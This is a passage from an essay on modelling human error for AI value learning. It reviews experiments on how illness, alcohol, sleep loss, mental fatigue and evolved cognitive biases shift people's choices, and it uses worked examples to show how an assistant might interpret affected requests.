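Illness also made volunteers less willing to exert real effort for small payments. In *Effort but not Reward Sensitivity is Altered by Acute Sickness* (2017), Draper, Koch and colleagues made 14 young men ill with endotoxin and gave 15 others a placebo. The men could accept or refuse offers of 1 to 15 apples, worth 3 cents each, for squeezing a handle at between 10 and 80 percent of their full strength. Two hours after the injection, the ill men refused more of the hardest offers than the placebo group did. Larger rewards still attracted the ill men as much as before, and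 all of them could do the hardest squeeze when asked. By five hours the difference had gone.

The ill men could therefore tell a good offer from a bad one and had the strength to take it, but they weighed effort differently. In the standard formula, this looks like a shift in U or b rather than a fall in β.

Harrison, Voon and colleagues (2016) tested the same distinction more directly in *A Neurocomputational Account of How Inflammation Enhances Sensitivity to Punishments Versus Rewards*. They gave 24 volunteers a typhoid vaccine on one day and salt water on another. The vaccine causes a mild immune response, and here it increased fatigue without causing a measurable fever. About three hours later, the volunteers learned by trial and error which of two symbols usually won £1 and which of two others usually lost £1.

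Harrison and colleagues fitted each person's choices with a model much like the standard formula. It had separate numbers for how randomly the person chose (roughly the reciprocal of β), how fast they learned, and how much a win or loss mattered to them. The vaccine made losses matter more but had no significant effect on randomness or learning speed. The evidence is thin, because the effect on losses only just passed the usual threshold (p = 0.047) and a sample of this size could miss a moderate rise in randomness. But very few studies of an impairment have estimated noise and value separately, which a mistake model requires.

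Other results make the direction of the effect less clear. *Does the Punishment Fit the Crime (and Immune System)?* argues that inflammation makes people less sensitive to punishment, on the theory that a body fighting for survival has less reason to invest in the future. One of its three studies found harsher criminal penalties in places with more infectious disease. This is much weaker evidence than a study with randomised injections, because those places also differ in many other ways.

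The options a researcher offers seem to matter too. Skarp and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which ill people were more willing to work for money when they had to choose between a hard task and an easy one. Draper's volunteers, who could choose to do nothing, became less willing to work when ill. An assistant that asks an ill person to choose between two options might therefore get a different picture of their wishes from one that offers a single option they can decline.

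A single value of b also does not fit every ill person. *Inflammation-induced depressed mood and reward responsivity as a function of age* reports a trial with women in which endotoxin lowered mood in younger participants but not older ones, and weakened learning from rewards in both groups. *Inflammatory Exposure and Depression in Older Adults With Insomnia* reports a trial with 160 older adults in which endotoxin lowered mood more, and for longer, in people with insomnia than in people who slept well.

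### Whether illness is a strategy or damage

Benjamin Hart, a veterinarian at the University of California, Davis, argued in a 1988 review that a sick animal's behaviour is "an organized, evolved behavioral strategy" for helping fever fight infection, and not simply the result of a body working badly (quoted in Kelley and Kent, 2020, *The Legacy of Sickness Behaviors*).

Fever slows the growth of many microbes, but it uses a lot of energy. *So Many Faces, Phases, and Facets, Sickness Behavior Beyond Disciplines* explains that Hart thought the other symptoms helped to save energy for it. An animal that curls up loses less heat, and one without an appetite saves the energy it would have used looking for food. *How Does the Social Grouping of Animals in Nature Protect Against Sickness?* points out that a wild animal has to hunt or forage for every meal, which is why losing its appetite can help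 even when it needs energy for a fever.

Hart's account predicts that the lethargy of illness depends on signals to the brain, so blocking them should restore normal behaviour even while the body is still ill. Kelley and Kent describe an experiment on rats that fits this prediction. The experimenters injected interleukin-1, a protein that immune cells release during infection. The rats developed a fever, and their lever-pressing for food fell by about 90 percent, as did their interest in an unfamiliar young rat. When the experimenters first blocked the receptors for interleukin-1 in the brain, the rats still developed a fever and a raised metabolism, but they also still worked for food and investigated the unfamiliar rat.

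Biologists have since traced some of the neural pathways behind sickness behaviour. Ilanges, Shiao and colleagues (2022), in *Brainstem ADCYAP1+ neurons control multiple aspects of sickness behaviour*, found a group of brainstem cells in mice that can control several of the responses to endotoxin. According to *An airway-to-brain sensory pathway mediates influenza-induced sickness*, a small cluster of sensory neurons in mice with influenza detects prostaglandin, a chemical that infected tissue makes. Cutting the nerve that carries the neurons' signal made the mice act less sick, and so did ibuprofen.

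Sick animals also adjust their behaviour to their circumstances, which a damaged machine would not do. *Female presence does not increase testosterone but still ameliorates sickness behaviours* reports that male Japanese quail acted less sick when a female was present, and cites a similar finding in zebra finches. Skarp and colleagues cite experiments in which sick mouse mothers built sturdier nests and retrieved more of their pups when the room was cold.

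This evidence makes it hard to argue that ordinary sickness behaviour is only damage, but there is less evidence that it helps the sick animal recover. *Why Do We Feel Sick When Infected* highlights a 1979 experiment in which many mice with a bacterial infection died after researchers force-fed them, but notes that the result remained largely isolated. The paper also raises the possibility that sickness behaviour evolved to protect relatives by keeping the sick animal away from them. *No evidence for kin protection in the expression of sickness behaviors* tested that idea in house mice and found no support for it.

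*Infection increases activity via Toll dependent and independent mechanisms in Drosophila melanogaster* offers two more rival explanations for why illness changes behaviour. Some changes may benefit the microbe, and others may benefit nobody and result from two complicated systems interacting. Severe illness can turn a useful response into a harmful one. *Sickness behaviour pushed too far* argues that in conditions such as malaria and sepsis, the body overproduces immune signals that protect it at lower levels. A delirious patient's requests therefore deserve less trust than those of someone with a cold.

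How much an assistant should trust an ill person's request depends more on what they are deciding than on how ill they are. Suppose someone with influenza asks it to cancel dinner tonight and also a walking holiday in three months. Dinner really has become worse for them, so the assistant should cancel it. They will almost certainly be well in time for the holiday, but from bed it sounds just as exhausting as dinner. Their wish to cancel the holiday reflects what psychologists call projection bias, the tendency to assume that one's present preferences will last.

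Waiting helps with the second request. *Inflammatory models of depression in rodents and humans* reports that most effects of an endotoxin injection fade within six hours, although Skarp's volunteers still wanted to be in their own beds more than usual after seven and a half hours. Influenza lasts for days, but the holiday company will usually wait that long.

Illness probably also lowers β for questions that take concentration. Skarp and colleagues list attentional deficits among the usual effects of illness and cite evidence that ill people are less willing to make mental effort. Someone with a fever who has to compare two pension plans may pick one just to finish.

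### When the illness does not pass

Seriously ill people have to make treatment decisions that cannot wait for them to recover. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies with 5,711 patients who stated their wishes about end-of-life care at least twice. In 10 of the studies, at least half the patients changed their answer.

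This figure exaggerates how unreliable illness makes such wishes, because the review counts a patient as unstable if they change any answer even once. Patients who answer more often therefore have more chances to be counted as unstable. Suppose a patient has a steady preference between two options but gives the wrong answer 10 percent of the time, out of confusion or by ticking the wrong box. The chance of at least one change is 18 percent with two assessments and 52 percent with seven, the range in the reviewed studies. Murali and colleagues found more instability in studies with more assessments and took this as a sign that preferences are highly dynamic, but random errors would produce the same pattern.

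Some of the changes had a consistent direction, though, so noise does not explain all of them. In one study, patients who felt hopeless tended to move from wanting a longer life towards wanting a better one. In another, patients who had recently been in hospital moved towards wanting to die at home. In a third, patients who misunderstood their prognosis moved towards more aggressive treatment. These look like three different processes. Hopelessness could be a passing mood that biases the answer or a fair response to the patient's prospects. People learn what hospital is like by staying there, so their later answer may be better informed. Misunderstanding a prognosis is a factual error, which a doctor can correct without changing the patient's values.

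Some wishes are more stable than others. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks after an acute illness and asked them how important six aims were. Only 61 percent gave a stable answer about extending life, while at least 80 percent did for each of the other five aims, which included being comfortable and remaining independent. An assistant that used a single β for "seriously ill", whatever the subject, would trust such a person too little about comfort and too much about extending life.

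### How alcohol narrows attention

The psychologists Claude Steele and Robert Josephs proposed the theory of alcohol myopia in 1990. As *Alcohol myopia and goal commitment* summarises it, alcohol reduces how much a person can process at once, so drunk people respond disproportionately to whatever is most noticeable and neglect the rest. This differs from the common claim that drunk people lose their inhibitions, which suggests that alcohol always pushes them towards whatever they usually hold back from.

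Another calculation with invented numbers shows how this differs from a fixed push. Suppose another bottle would give the drinker 3 units of pleasure tonight but lose them 4 units tomorrow through a headache and a broken plan, a net loss of 1 unit. With β = 1 and full attention, they order it 27 percent of the time. Now suppose alcohol cuts the weight of anything that isn't in front of them to a quarter. With the bottle in view, the pleasure still counts as 3 but tomorrow's loss counts as only 1, so they order it 88 percent of the time. If they instead notice a note on the table about tomorrow's plan, the pleasure counts as 0.75 and the loss as 4, so they order it only 4 percent of the time, much less often than when sober.

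In the formula, b is 3 towards the bottle in the first case and 2.25 against it in the second, although the person is equally drunk in both. An assistant that stores one b for "drunk" will get one of the cases badly wrong.

Experiments on risk support both halves of this prediction. *Alcohol consumption and the intention to engage in unprotected sex* (Rehm, Shield and colleagues, 2012) pooled 12 experiments in which people drank alcohol or something else and then said how likely they were to have unprotected sex. Each additional 0.01 percentage point of blood alcohol raised the stated likelihood by about 5 percent. In such experiments, participants usually watch or read something that makes the temptation vivid. *Alcohol Myopia and Condom Use* (MacDonald, Fong and colleagues, 2000) used a hand stamp reading "AIDS KILLS" to make the danger vivid instead. Drunk people who had the stamp gave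 answers at least as cautious as sober people's.

Aggression follows the same pattern. According to *Alcohol and Violence in the Emergency Room*, the theory implies that a provoked drunk person won't necessarily become aggressive if a peaceful response is more noticeable. Other limits on attention work the same way. In experiments described in *Taming the white bear*, dieters who had to perform a distracting mental task ate more than undistracted dieters when surrounded by reminders of food, and less when surrounded by reminders of their diet.

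The results of a bar experiment fit the theory less well. In *Alcohol increases inattentional blindness when cognitive resources are not consumed*, Harvey, Bayless and Hyams (2017) tested whether drinkers busy with a visual task would miss something unexpected in plain sight. They predicted that alcohol would make people miss more, especially during a hard task. Instead, alcohol had this effect when the task left drinkers with attention to spare. A hard task may already use up a sober person's attention, leaving little for alcohol to remove, but the theory as originally stated did not predict this.

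The evidence that drunkenness makes people impatient is surprisingly weak. Ortner, MacDonald and Olmstead (2003), in *Alcohol Intoxication Reduces Impulsivity in the Delay-Discounting Paradigm*, offered drunk and sober people choices between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger sum later. The drunk people were more patient. Alcohol myopia can explain this, because sums of money on a questionnaire are less tempting than an open bottle, and the larger number may be more noticeable. But because the theory can explain both patience and impatience, it is only useful to an assistant that knows in advance which cue the person will notice.

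The evidence on moral choice is weaker still. *The Drunk Utilitarian* (Duke and Bègue, 2015) questioned 103 people in bars about dilemmas in which killing one person would save several others. Those with more alcohol in their blood were more willing to kill the one. But people who drink more may already differ from those who drink less. *Alcohol, Empathy, and Morality* (Francis, Gummerum and colleagues, 2019) assigned people to drink alcohol or a placebo, and found that alcohol did not change their moral choices. An assistant therefore has little reason to apply a bias term to a drunk person's moral opinions.

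What a drunk person notices depends partly on their personal history. In a discussion of risky sex, *The associations among personality, alcohol-related Protective Behavioural Strategies (PBS), alcohol consumption* suggests that someone who mostly thinks of the benefits when sober will think of little else when drunk, and that the same holds for someone who mostly thinks of the risks. The assistant could learn something about which of these a person tends to focus on from how they talk when sober.

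The assistant's own question is also a cue. If it replies at midnight, "You told me at noon that you wanted to stop. Do you still want the bottle?", a drunk person may well say no, for much the same reason that the sight of the bottle made them say yes. The assistant should not count that "no" as independent support for what the person said at noon.

### Whether people are adapted to alcohol

Human ancestors have long eaten alcohol, since yeast makes it in ripe fruit. In *Hominids Adapted to Metabolize Ethanol Long Before Human-Directed Fermentation*, Carrigan, Uryasev and colleagues (2015) studied ADH4, an enzyme that breaks down alcohol in the gut. They inferred the genetic sequences of extinct primates' versions from those of living primates, then made the enzymes and tested them. About 10 million years ago, in a common ancestor of humans, chimpanzees and gorillas, a single mutation made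 the enzyme about 40 times better at breaking down ethanol. They connect the change with a move towards life on the ground, where fallen fruit ferments.

So human bodies are adapted to clear alcohol efficiently, but this does not make drunkenness an adaptation. If anything, an enzyme that removes ethanol before it builds up in the blood suggests that being drunk was harmful. Fermenting fruit also contains far less alcohol than wine, and distilled spirits are too recent for human judgement to have evolved to cope with them.

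The biologist Robert Dudley has proposed that primates evolved a liking for the smell and taste of alcohol because it led them to ripe fruit. This "drunken monkey" hypothesis could explain why people want a drink, but it gives no reason to expect them to choose well after several. Edward Slingerland (2021) goes further in *Drunk*, arguing that intoxication itself was useful because it helped people trust strangers and cooperate in large groups. If he is right, a tipsy person's wish to befriend strangers may serve some purpose, though it would still be hard to find one in their wish to make an expensive purchase.

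If the brain has no evolved response to a poison, the errors the poison causes should reflect how the brain is built, not what the drinker needs. These errors can still have a consistent direction. A car that loses its brakes going downhill reliably speeds up, though nobody designed brake failure to do that. Similarly, alcohol reduces a person's ability to keep several considerations in mind, so they act on whichever one remains. The errors should also grow with the dose. Unlike a sick mouse's behaviour, which adjusts when the nest gets cold, they should respond to circumstances only through what the person happens to notice.

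This gives the assistant a reason to treat an ill person's unusual requests differently from a drunk person's. An ill person's new wish to go to bed is probably good for them, but no similar argument supports a drunk person's new wish for another bottle, so the assistant needs some other reason to grant it. The person's right to decide may be such a reason, but that is a separate question from whether they judge well.

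### Lost sleep

The best-known measure of sleep loss compares it with alcohol. In *Fatigue, Alcohol and Performance Impairment*, Dawson and Reid (1997) tested the hand–eye coordination of 40 people as they stayed awake for 28 hours on one occasion and drank steadily on another. After 17 hours awake, people performed about as badly as they did with a blood alcohol level of 0.05 percent, a legal limit for driving in many countries, and after 24 hours, about as badly as at 0.10 percent.

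Road safety campaigns often quote this comparison between sleeplessness and drunkenness, and it does show that a sleepless night is serious, but it is based on how well people keep a cursor on a target. Two people can be equally bad at that for different reasons and make quite different mistakes about what to buy. So a designer shouldn't reuse the drunk row of a mistake model for someone who has been up all night.

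Studies of how sleep loss affects decisions mostly find harm, though less consistently. In a recent scoping review, *Examining the Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Decision-Making*, 16 of the 25 articles linked sleep loss to worse decisions. *Fear/Anxiety and Sleep Deprivation Combine to Predict Courage* cites another review in which 25 of 32 studies linked sleep loss to riskier decisions. These tallies are a crude guide because they give small studies the same weight as large ones and leave out unpublished results.

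The type of sleep loss may matter as much as the amount. In one study in the scoping review, people took more risks after several short nights but not after a single night without sleep. In another, several short nights impaired people's ability to combine different pieces of information more than one sleepless night did. Someone who sleeps five hours a night for a week may not feel unusually tired or mention it, so an assistant could easily miss the more harmful pattern.

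For *Sleep deprivation alters utilization of negative feedback in risky decision-making*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) kept 37 male students awake for 36 hours and had them bet on dice. The students made riskier bets as the hours went by. They still responded normally to wins, but they made worse use of the information from losses. This is a bias, because a student who learns less from losses than from wins will systematically overrate the gamble.

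The sleeplessness result is also the opposite of what Harrison and colleagues found after a vaccine, which made losses weigh more. The contrast is tentative because the two experiments used different tasks. If it holds up, a mistake model that grouped illness and sleeplessness as "unwell" would correct for one of them in the wrong direction.

Sleep loss and illness have overlapping effects on the body. Ballesio, Fiori and Lombardo (2025), in *Effects of Experimental Sleep Deprivation on Peripheral Inflammation*, combined 35 studies and found that three or more nights of about four and a half hours' sleep raised two markers of inflammation, by 0.42 and 0.76 standard deviations. Skarp and colleagues note that, on a similar questionnaire, people short of sleep, like ill people, wanted more rest and more care from a partner, and less exercise and company. Unlike ill people, they did not want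 their parents or lose much of their appetite.

Like illness, sleep loss partly changes what is good for a person. Someone who has been awake for 30 hours is right to want to go to bed. But sleep loss also leads people to make riskier bets on dice, and it is hard to see why natural selection would have favoured that. The simplest explanation is that sleepiness evolved to make people go to bed, and that the bad bets are a side effect of staying up.

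Time of day may also affect judgement. In *Time of Day and Sleep Deprivation Effects on Risky Decision Making*, Ruiz-Herrera, Friedman and colleagues (2024) kept 13 people awake for 39 hours under constant conditions. Every two hours, the participants pumped up a virtual balloon that earned more as it grew and paid nothing if it burst. Their appetite for risk varied over the period. The drinker's midnight messages may therefore differ from the noon ones even without wine, partly because of the hour.

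### Judges before lunch

The most famous evidence that tired people decide badly comes from Israeli parole hearings. In *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) analysed 1,112 rulings by eight judges, whose working day was split into three sessions by two food breaks. The judges ruled in favour of about 65 percent of prisoners at the start of a session and nearly none by the end, and the rate returned to about 65 percent after a break. Danziger and colleagues suggested that making many decisions in a row tires judges, who then choose the easier option of leaving the prisoner where they are.

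If fatigue caused the whole fall from 65 percent to 5 percent, it would be an enormous bias. The fall is a shift of about 3.6 in log-odds, as large as the effects of injecting people with endotoxin. Attributing it to fatigue assumes that the order of the cases was unrelated to their merits, which critics soon disputed.

Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked Factors in the Analysis of Parole Decisions*, asked people who took part in the hearings how the cases were ordered. They learned that the board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before it took a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. Those prisoners won 15 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for prisoners with a lawyer. A session could therefore end in refusals even if the judges were no more tired than in the morning.

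Lawyers can't explain the whole pattern. Even if every early case had a lawyer and every late one had none, the rate would fall only from 35 to 15 percent, much less than the fall Danziger and colleagues reported. They replied that the decline remained when they accounted for lawyers.

Glöckner (2016), in *The Irrational Hungry Judge Effect Revisited*, showed that the way judges schedule cases could also explain the decline in favourable rulings before a break. Favourable rulings took about 7.4 minutes and refusals about 5.2. A judge with a few minutes left before lunch might sensibly put off a case that looks long and take a short one, and short cases are mostly refusals. Glöckner simulated judges who planned their time like this and never got tired, and their favourable rulings also declined towards the break. He concluded that the original analysis overstated the effect of fatigue, although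 some effect might remain.

Mehmood, Seror and Chen (2023) found the opposite effect in a much larger study of hungry judges, *Ramadan Fasting Increases Leniency in Judges from Pakistan and India*. They examined about half a million cases and found that Muslim judges acquitted more often during the fast, and more so when the fasting day was longer. Ramadan is also a time of religious reflection, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of hunger alone. Still, it would be unwise to build a mistake model that assumes hunger makes people harsher.

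The dispute shows how a system that learns values from behaviour can go wrong. Given only the rulings and the time of day, it would have inferred a large bias from fatigue, and it would have been wrong about at least part of that bias because it had no data on who scheduled the cases. The drinker's midnight messages could mislead it in the same way if the drinker only writes at midnight on days when something has gone badly.

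### Ego depletion and the cost of effort

Danziger's explanation drew on the theory of ego depletion, which holds that self-control uses up a limited supply, so a person who has just resisted one temptation will be worse at resisting the next. In a typical experiment, people do a task that needs self-control, such as crossing out letters according to an awkward rule, and then an unrelated task that also needs it. A control group gets an easy version of the first task. A 2010 meta-analysis of 198 such tests put the average effect at 0.62 standard deviations, which is fairly large for psychology.

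The ego-depletion effect almost disappeared when many laboratories ran the same experiment following a plan published in advance. Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, collected results from 2,141 people in 23 laboratories and found an effect of 0.04. Defenders of the theory objected that the first task had not been depleting enough. Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, then let specialists in the field help choose the tasks, and found an effect of 0.06 among 3,531 people in 36 laboratories.

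An effect that small hardly matters for an assistant. If β is 1 and a person normally picks the better option 88 percent of the time, a few minutes of self-control beforehand would barely change that figure. Journals' preference for positive results probably inflated the earlier estimate a lot.

But the null results come from short tasks, whereas most people who complain of mental exhaustion have been working all day. In *A Neuro-Metabolic Account of Why Daylong Cognitive Work Alters the Control of Economic Decisions* (Wiehler, Branzoli and colleagues, 2022), one group did hard mental tasks for about six hours while another did easy versions. By the end, the first group leaned more towards rewards that came sooner and took less effort. This is one modest-sized study, and it still needs the kind of replication test that ego depletion failed, but it suggests that a day of hard thinking does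 create a bias.

If willpower doesn't run out, something else must explain why concentrating feels unpleasant. In *An Opportunity Cost Model of Subjective Effort and Task Performance*, Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues (2013) propose that the feeling of effort evolved as a running estimate of what a person gives up by continuing a task. A mind can do only a few demanding things at once, so someone filling in a tax form can't also plan dinner or talk to a friend. On their account, as working on the form brings less benefit and the alternatives look better, the feeling grows until the person stops or concentrates less.

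If tiredness reflects what else a person could be doing, as Kurzban argues, a large enough reward should restore most of their performance. The other theory predicts that it won't, because a reward can't refill a supply that has run out. On Kurzban's account, a tired person's β therefore depends on how much the question matters to them. Someone at the end of a long day might choose almost at random between two brands of printer paper and still choose well between two schools for their child.

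Wiehler and colleagues favour a third explanation. After hard mental work, they found more glutamate, a chemical that neurons use to signal, in a region at the front of the brain. They think the brain avoids further effort partly to stop glutamate from accumulating. Mental fatigue would then have a physical basis, though not the depleted resource that the original theory proposed. Like the second explanation, this one treats the wish to stop as reasonable. The two differ over how much of a tired person's judgement a good enough reason can restore, which affects whether an assistant should ask them an important question carefully now or wait until they have slept. If the person is short of sleep, waiting is safer, because motivation can't make up for lost sleep indefinitely.

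The table sets out what a first version of a mistake model could assume for each condition.

| Condition | Likely direction of error | Strength of evidence | Questions affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short illness | Avoids effort and company and may overweight losses; assumes that these wants will last | Good for the change in wants, from small randomised experiments; weak for losses | Plans for after recovery, and anything that takes concentration. Wishes for rest and care are mostly sound |
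| Serious illness | Varies with mood, recent experience and beliefs about prognosis | Moderate that answers change; weak on how much of the change is error | How far to prolong life; much less so comfort and independence |
| Alcohol | Towards whatever the person notices most, often the immediate temptation | Moderate for risk; weak and conflicting for delay and moral choice | More drink, sex, quarrels and impulsive purchases |
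| Lost sleep | Towards risk, with too little learning from losses; lapses of attention | Good for attention; moderate for risk, with inconsistent studies | Gambles and decisions that combine several facts. The wish for sleep is sound |
| A few minutes of self-control | Almost none | Good, from two large replications | Practically none |
| A day of hard mental work | Towards the easy, immediate or default option | Weak to moderate; the parole study is disputed | Long comparisons, and choices with low stakes |

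## Cognitive biases as heuristics from an earlier environment

People who are sober, healthy and well rested still make predictable mistakes. For example, they learn to fear snakes more easily than damaged electrical sockets, although the sockets are more dangerous in most modern homes. An assistant can't avoid such mistakes by waiting until morning, because the person will still have the same biases. It has to know which questions trigger a bias and how that bias changes the answer.

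In *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment*, Dearnaley suggests that cognitive biases come from misapplied mental shortcuts (heuristics) "and/or" the flaws of a recently evolved intelligence. But these two explanations differ greatly in how useful they are to a learner.

Suppose someone judges how common a danger is by how easily they can recall a case. This works in a village of a hundred people, where everyone hears about every accident, but works badly for someone who watches the news from a country of 60 million. If the bias is an old shortcut, the assistant can trust this person about how often the lift in their building breaks down, but should check their estimate of how common kidnappings are. If the bias is a flaw in a young intelligence, the assistant can't identify the questions where it does no harm. It could expect at most that people do worse on more abstract questions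 and better with pencil and paper.

The evolutionary psychologists Haselton and Buss (2003), in *Biases in Social Judgment*, ask whether biases are design flaws or design features. Haselton, Bryant and colleagues (2009), in *Adaptive rationality*, mostly favour the second view. They sort biases into the limits of generally useful heuristics, errors that did little harm to human ancestors, and artefacts of experiments that pose questions in unnatural ways. They accept that evolution also leaves real flaws, such as the blind spot in each eye, which exists because the retina is installed backwards, but they expect such flaws to be rare or minor.

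Their main reason is that humans have thrived in a wide range of environments and solved hard problems of cooperation. This shows that human judgement works well overall. But a species can thrive with many flaws, so a designer shouldn't assume that every bias has a hidden use.

### Error management

Smoke detector manufacturers accept many annoying false alarms, such as when someone burns toast, because missing one fire can be fatal. In 2000, Haselton and Buss proposed error management theory, the idea that natural selection has tuned human judgement in the same way. Haselton and Nettle set out the mathematics in *The Paranoid Optimist* (2006).

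Suppose someone sees a long thin shape on a path and thinks it is a snake with probability p. If they jump back from a stick, they waste 1 unit of effort. If they stand still and it is a snake, they lose 20 units. To keep things simple, correct decisions cost nothing. The expected cost of jumping is then 1 − p, and the expected cost of standing still is 20p. Jumping is cheaper when 1 − p is less than 20p, which means when p is above 1/21, or about 5 percent. In general, if a miss costs z times as much as a false alarm, it is best to act when

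p > 1/(1 + z)

Haselton and Nettle suppose that sticks outnumber snakes nine to one. If ignoring a snake does 20 times as much harm as jumping at a stick, then over 100 encounters someone who always jumps makes 90 mistakes and suffers 90 units of harm, while someone who never jumps makes 10 mistakes and suffers 200. Always jumping leads to nine times as many mistakes but less than half the harm.

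They state the threshold as a likelihood ratio, the same quantity that gives the weight of a drunk person's report. If there are nine sticks to every snake and a miss is 20 times as bad as a needless jump, a person should jump whenever the ratio is above 9/20, or 0.45. They should therefore jump even when a stick is twice as likely as a snake to produce what they see. If a miss is 50 times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.18.

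The same reasoning can favour doubt. In another of their examples, a woman is deciding whether a man will stay to help raise a child. They assume that 60 percent of men would stay, and that she loses 5 units by rejecting a man who would stay and 30 by trusting one who would leave. She should then believe him only if the evidence is at least four times as likely to come from a man who would stay as from one who would leave, since (0.4/0.6) × (30/5) = 4.

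Many experiments fit the theory. People hear an approaching sound as closer than a receding one at the same distance, which gives them extra time to get out of the way. After seeing pictures paired at random with electric shocks, they overestimate how often the shocks came with snakes and spiders, but not with flowers, mushrooms or damaged electrical outlets. One bout of sickness after a meal can put a person off that food for years. Vampire bats, which drink blood from living animals and so have little to fear from spoiled food, don't form such aversions.

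A biased judgement can still carry a lot of information. In experiments by Haselton and Buss, men and women agreed closely about which behaviours on a date show more sexual interest (the correlation was above 0.9), but men inferred more interest overall. In the standard formula, b was well above zero and β was high, so a learner should subtract b and leave β unchanged.

Under the theory, not every biased response is a mistake, either. A person who once got ill from prawns may ask the assistant to leave them off the menu. The prawns in the shop are probably safe, but the person will still feel disgusted by them, so the request is a good guide to what they will enjoy.

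### Whether the bias lies in the belief or the choice

Someone might ask the assistant for the longer route home because the short one has snakes. If they overestimate the chance of meeting a snake, the assistant should tell them the real figure and ask again which route they want. But if they estimate it correctly and simply hate the idea of being bitten, they have made no mistake, and the assistant should plan the longer route.

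McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, object that error management theory does not distinguish what people believe from how they act. Haselton and Nettle define adopting a belief as behaving or reasoning as if it were true, so in their terms someone who jumps at a stick has "believed" it is a snake. McKay and Efferson reserve the term "cognitive bias" for beliefs that depart systematically from what Bayes' rule would give on the same evidence, so under their definition a person can jump at every stick without having a cognitive bias.

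They illustrate this with a story about the actor George Clooney in a bar. Suppose a missed romance is so much worse for him than a slap in the face that he should approach any woman with more than a 1 percent chance of being interested. If 2 percent of women are interested and he knows it, he will approach every woman and get slapped 98 percent of the time, even though his beliefs are accurate.

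The choice model is a version of the standard formula. The value of the longer route over the shorter one is zp − (1 − p), the expected loss from a bite minus the expected loss from a wasted detour. With z = 20, p = 0.1 and β = 1, this comes to 1.1, and the person picks the longer route 75 percent of the time. Someone who minds a bite less than half as much (z = 9.5) but thinks it twice as likely (p = 0.2) also picks it 75 percent of the time. A learner that sees only their choices can't distinguish the two people. If it attributes the caution to a bias and subtracts b, it will override the first person's values.

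A person who looks absurdly careful may have ordinary priorities, because a modest difference in how bad the two errors are is enough to produce very cautious behaviour. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the person should act above a probability of one half. If a miss is five times as bad, the threshold falls to one sixth, a drop of 33 percentage points. Raising the ratio from 20 to 50 lowers the threshold by less than 3 points.

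McKay and Efferson also find a gap in the evolutionary argument. The best way to deal with an approaching object is to know exactly when it will arrive and step aside early. Someone who wrongly believes it will arrive sooner has no advantage over someone who does this. Natural selection should therefore distort beliefs only if something prevents it from producing accurate ones. They suggest that the brain circuitry needed for accurate beliefs may take too many resources to build and run, but they leave that question to others.

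It is also hard to show that a belief is biased. McKay and Efferson discuss an experiment by Andreas Wilke and Clark Barrett in which people searched for fruit on a computer and guessed, at each step, whether the next spot would have any. The fruit appeared at random, like heads in a series of coin tosses, but people guessed as if it grew in clumps. Every correct guess earned the same amount, so caution couldn't explain the pattern. But because the fruit was random, every way of guessing earned the same on average, and people may have guessed this way without believing that the fruit grew in clumps. A better test would make the biased guess cost money.

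An assistant has an easier option than an experimenter who only watches people choose, because it can ask "How likely do you think that is?" before it asks "What would you like to do?" People may not know their own probabilities very well, but if someone puts the chance of a snake at one in three, the assistant can at least see that the problem is their estimate of the risk.

### Questions in an unfamiliar format

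Base-rate neglect, the tendency to ignore how common something is when judging a particular case, is one of the best-known errors about facts. Suppose 1 percent of people have a disease, a test detects it in 80 percent of those who have it, and it wrongly gives a positive result for 5 percent of those who don't. Someone who tests positive might conclude that they almost certainly have the disease. Bayes' rule gives a much lower figure:

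0.01 × 0.8 / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.14

The same information is easier to use as counts out of 1,000 people. Ten of them have the disease, and eight of the ten test positive. Of the 990 who don't have it, about 50 also test positive. So 58 people test positive, and eight of them, again about 14 percent, have the disease.

Psychologists call counts like these natural frequencies. Gerd Gigerenzer, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby have argued that people reason well with them because human ancestors met information one case after another rather than as percentages. This argument applies the central idea of ecological rationality, that a way of thinking is good or bad only in relation to an environment. Haselton and Nettle cite experiments by Cosmides and Tooby, and by Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage, in which some well-known errors shrank greatly or disappeared when the problem came in a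 familiar format. Haselton and colleagues therefore class some cases of base-rate neglect as artefacts of how experimenters pose the question.

Dearnaley's first explanation predicts this kind of result, and a designer can use it by having the assistant present risks as counts. But the result doesn't establish that the ancestral environment is the cause. The version with percentages takes three multiplications, an addition and a division, while the version with counts takes only an addition and a division. Counts would therefore help anyone with a limited capacity for abstract thought, so Dearnaley's second explanation predicts the result too. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would need formats that are equally easy to calculate with but differ in how familiar they would have been to a hunter-gatherer.

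Base-rate neglect distorts a person's estimate of a probability without changing their values. Someone with a positive result who asks the assistant to book an invasive follow-up test may wrongly think they are 80 percent likely to be ill. Or they may know that the figure is 14 percent and consider a missed disease at least seven times as bad as an unnecessary test, which would make the request sensible. The assistant can give them the figures for 1,000 people and ask again, but it shouldn't cancel the test just because people tend to neglect base rates.

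### Biases that save effort

Resource rationality, an approach associated with the cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, explains biases by the time and effort that thinking takes. Thinking about a question for longer can make an answer more accurate, but at some point the improvement isn't worth the extra time. On this view, a bias can be the error that remains when someone stops thinking at that point.

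Anchoring, the standard example, is the tendency for an estimate to stay too close to the first number a person considers. Suppose the assistant asks someone how much they would like to spend on a bottle of wine for a friend, and with unlimited time they would settle on £20. They start from the first price they see and adjust it. Each round of thought halves the remaining distance to £20, and they lose 1 unit for an error of £1. They stop when another round would lose them more than it gains.

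If each round of thought takes 3 units of effort and the person starts from £100, the first four rounds reduce the loss from error by 40, 20, 10 and 5 units. The fifth would reduce it by only 2.5, so they stop at £25. If they start from a slider set at £0, they stop at £15 by the same rule. The table adds a tired version of the person, for whom each round takes 8 units of effort, and a case where the tired person is ordering ten bottles, so an error matters ten times as much.

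| Situation | Answer when starting from £100 | Answer when starting from £0 |
|---|---|---|
| Rested, one bottle | £25 | £15 |
| Tired, one bottle | £30 | £10 |
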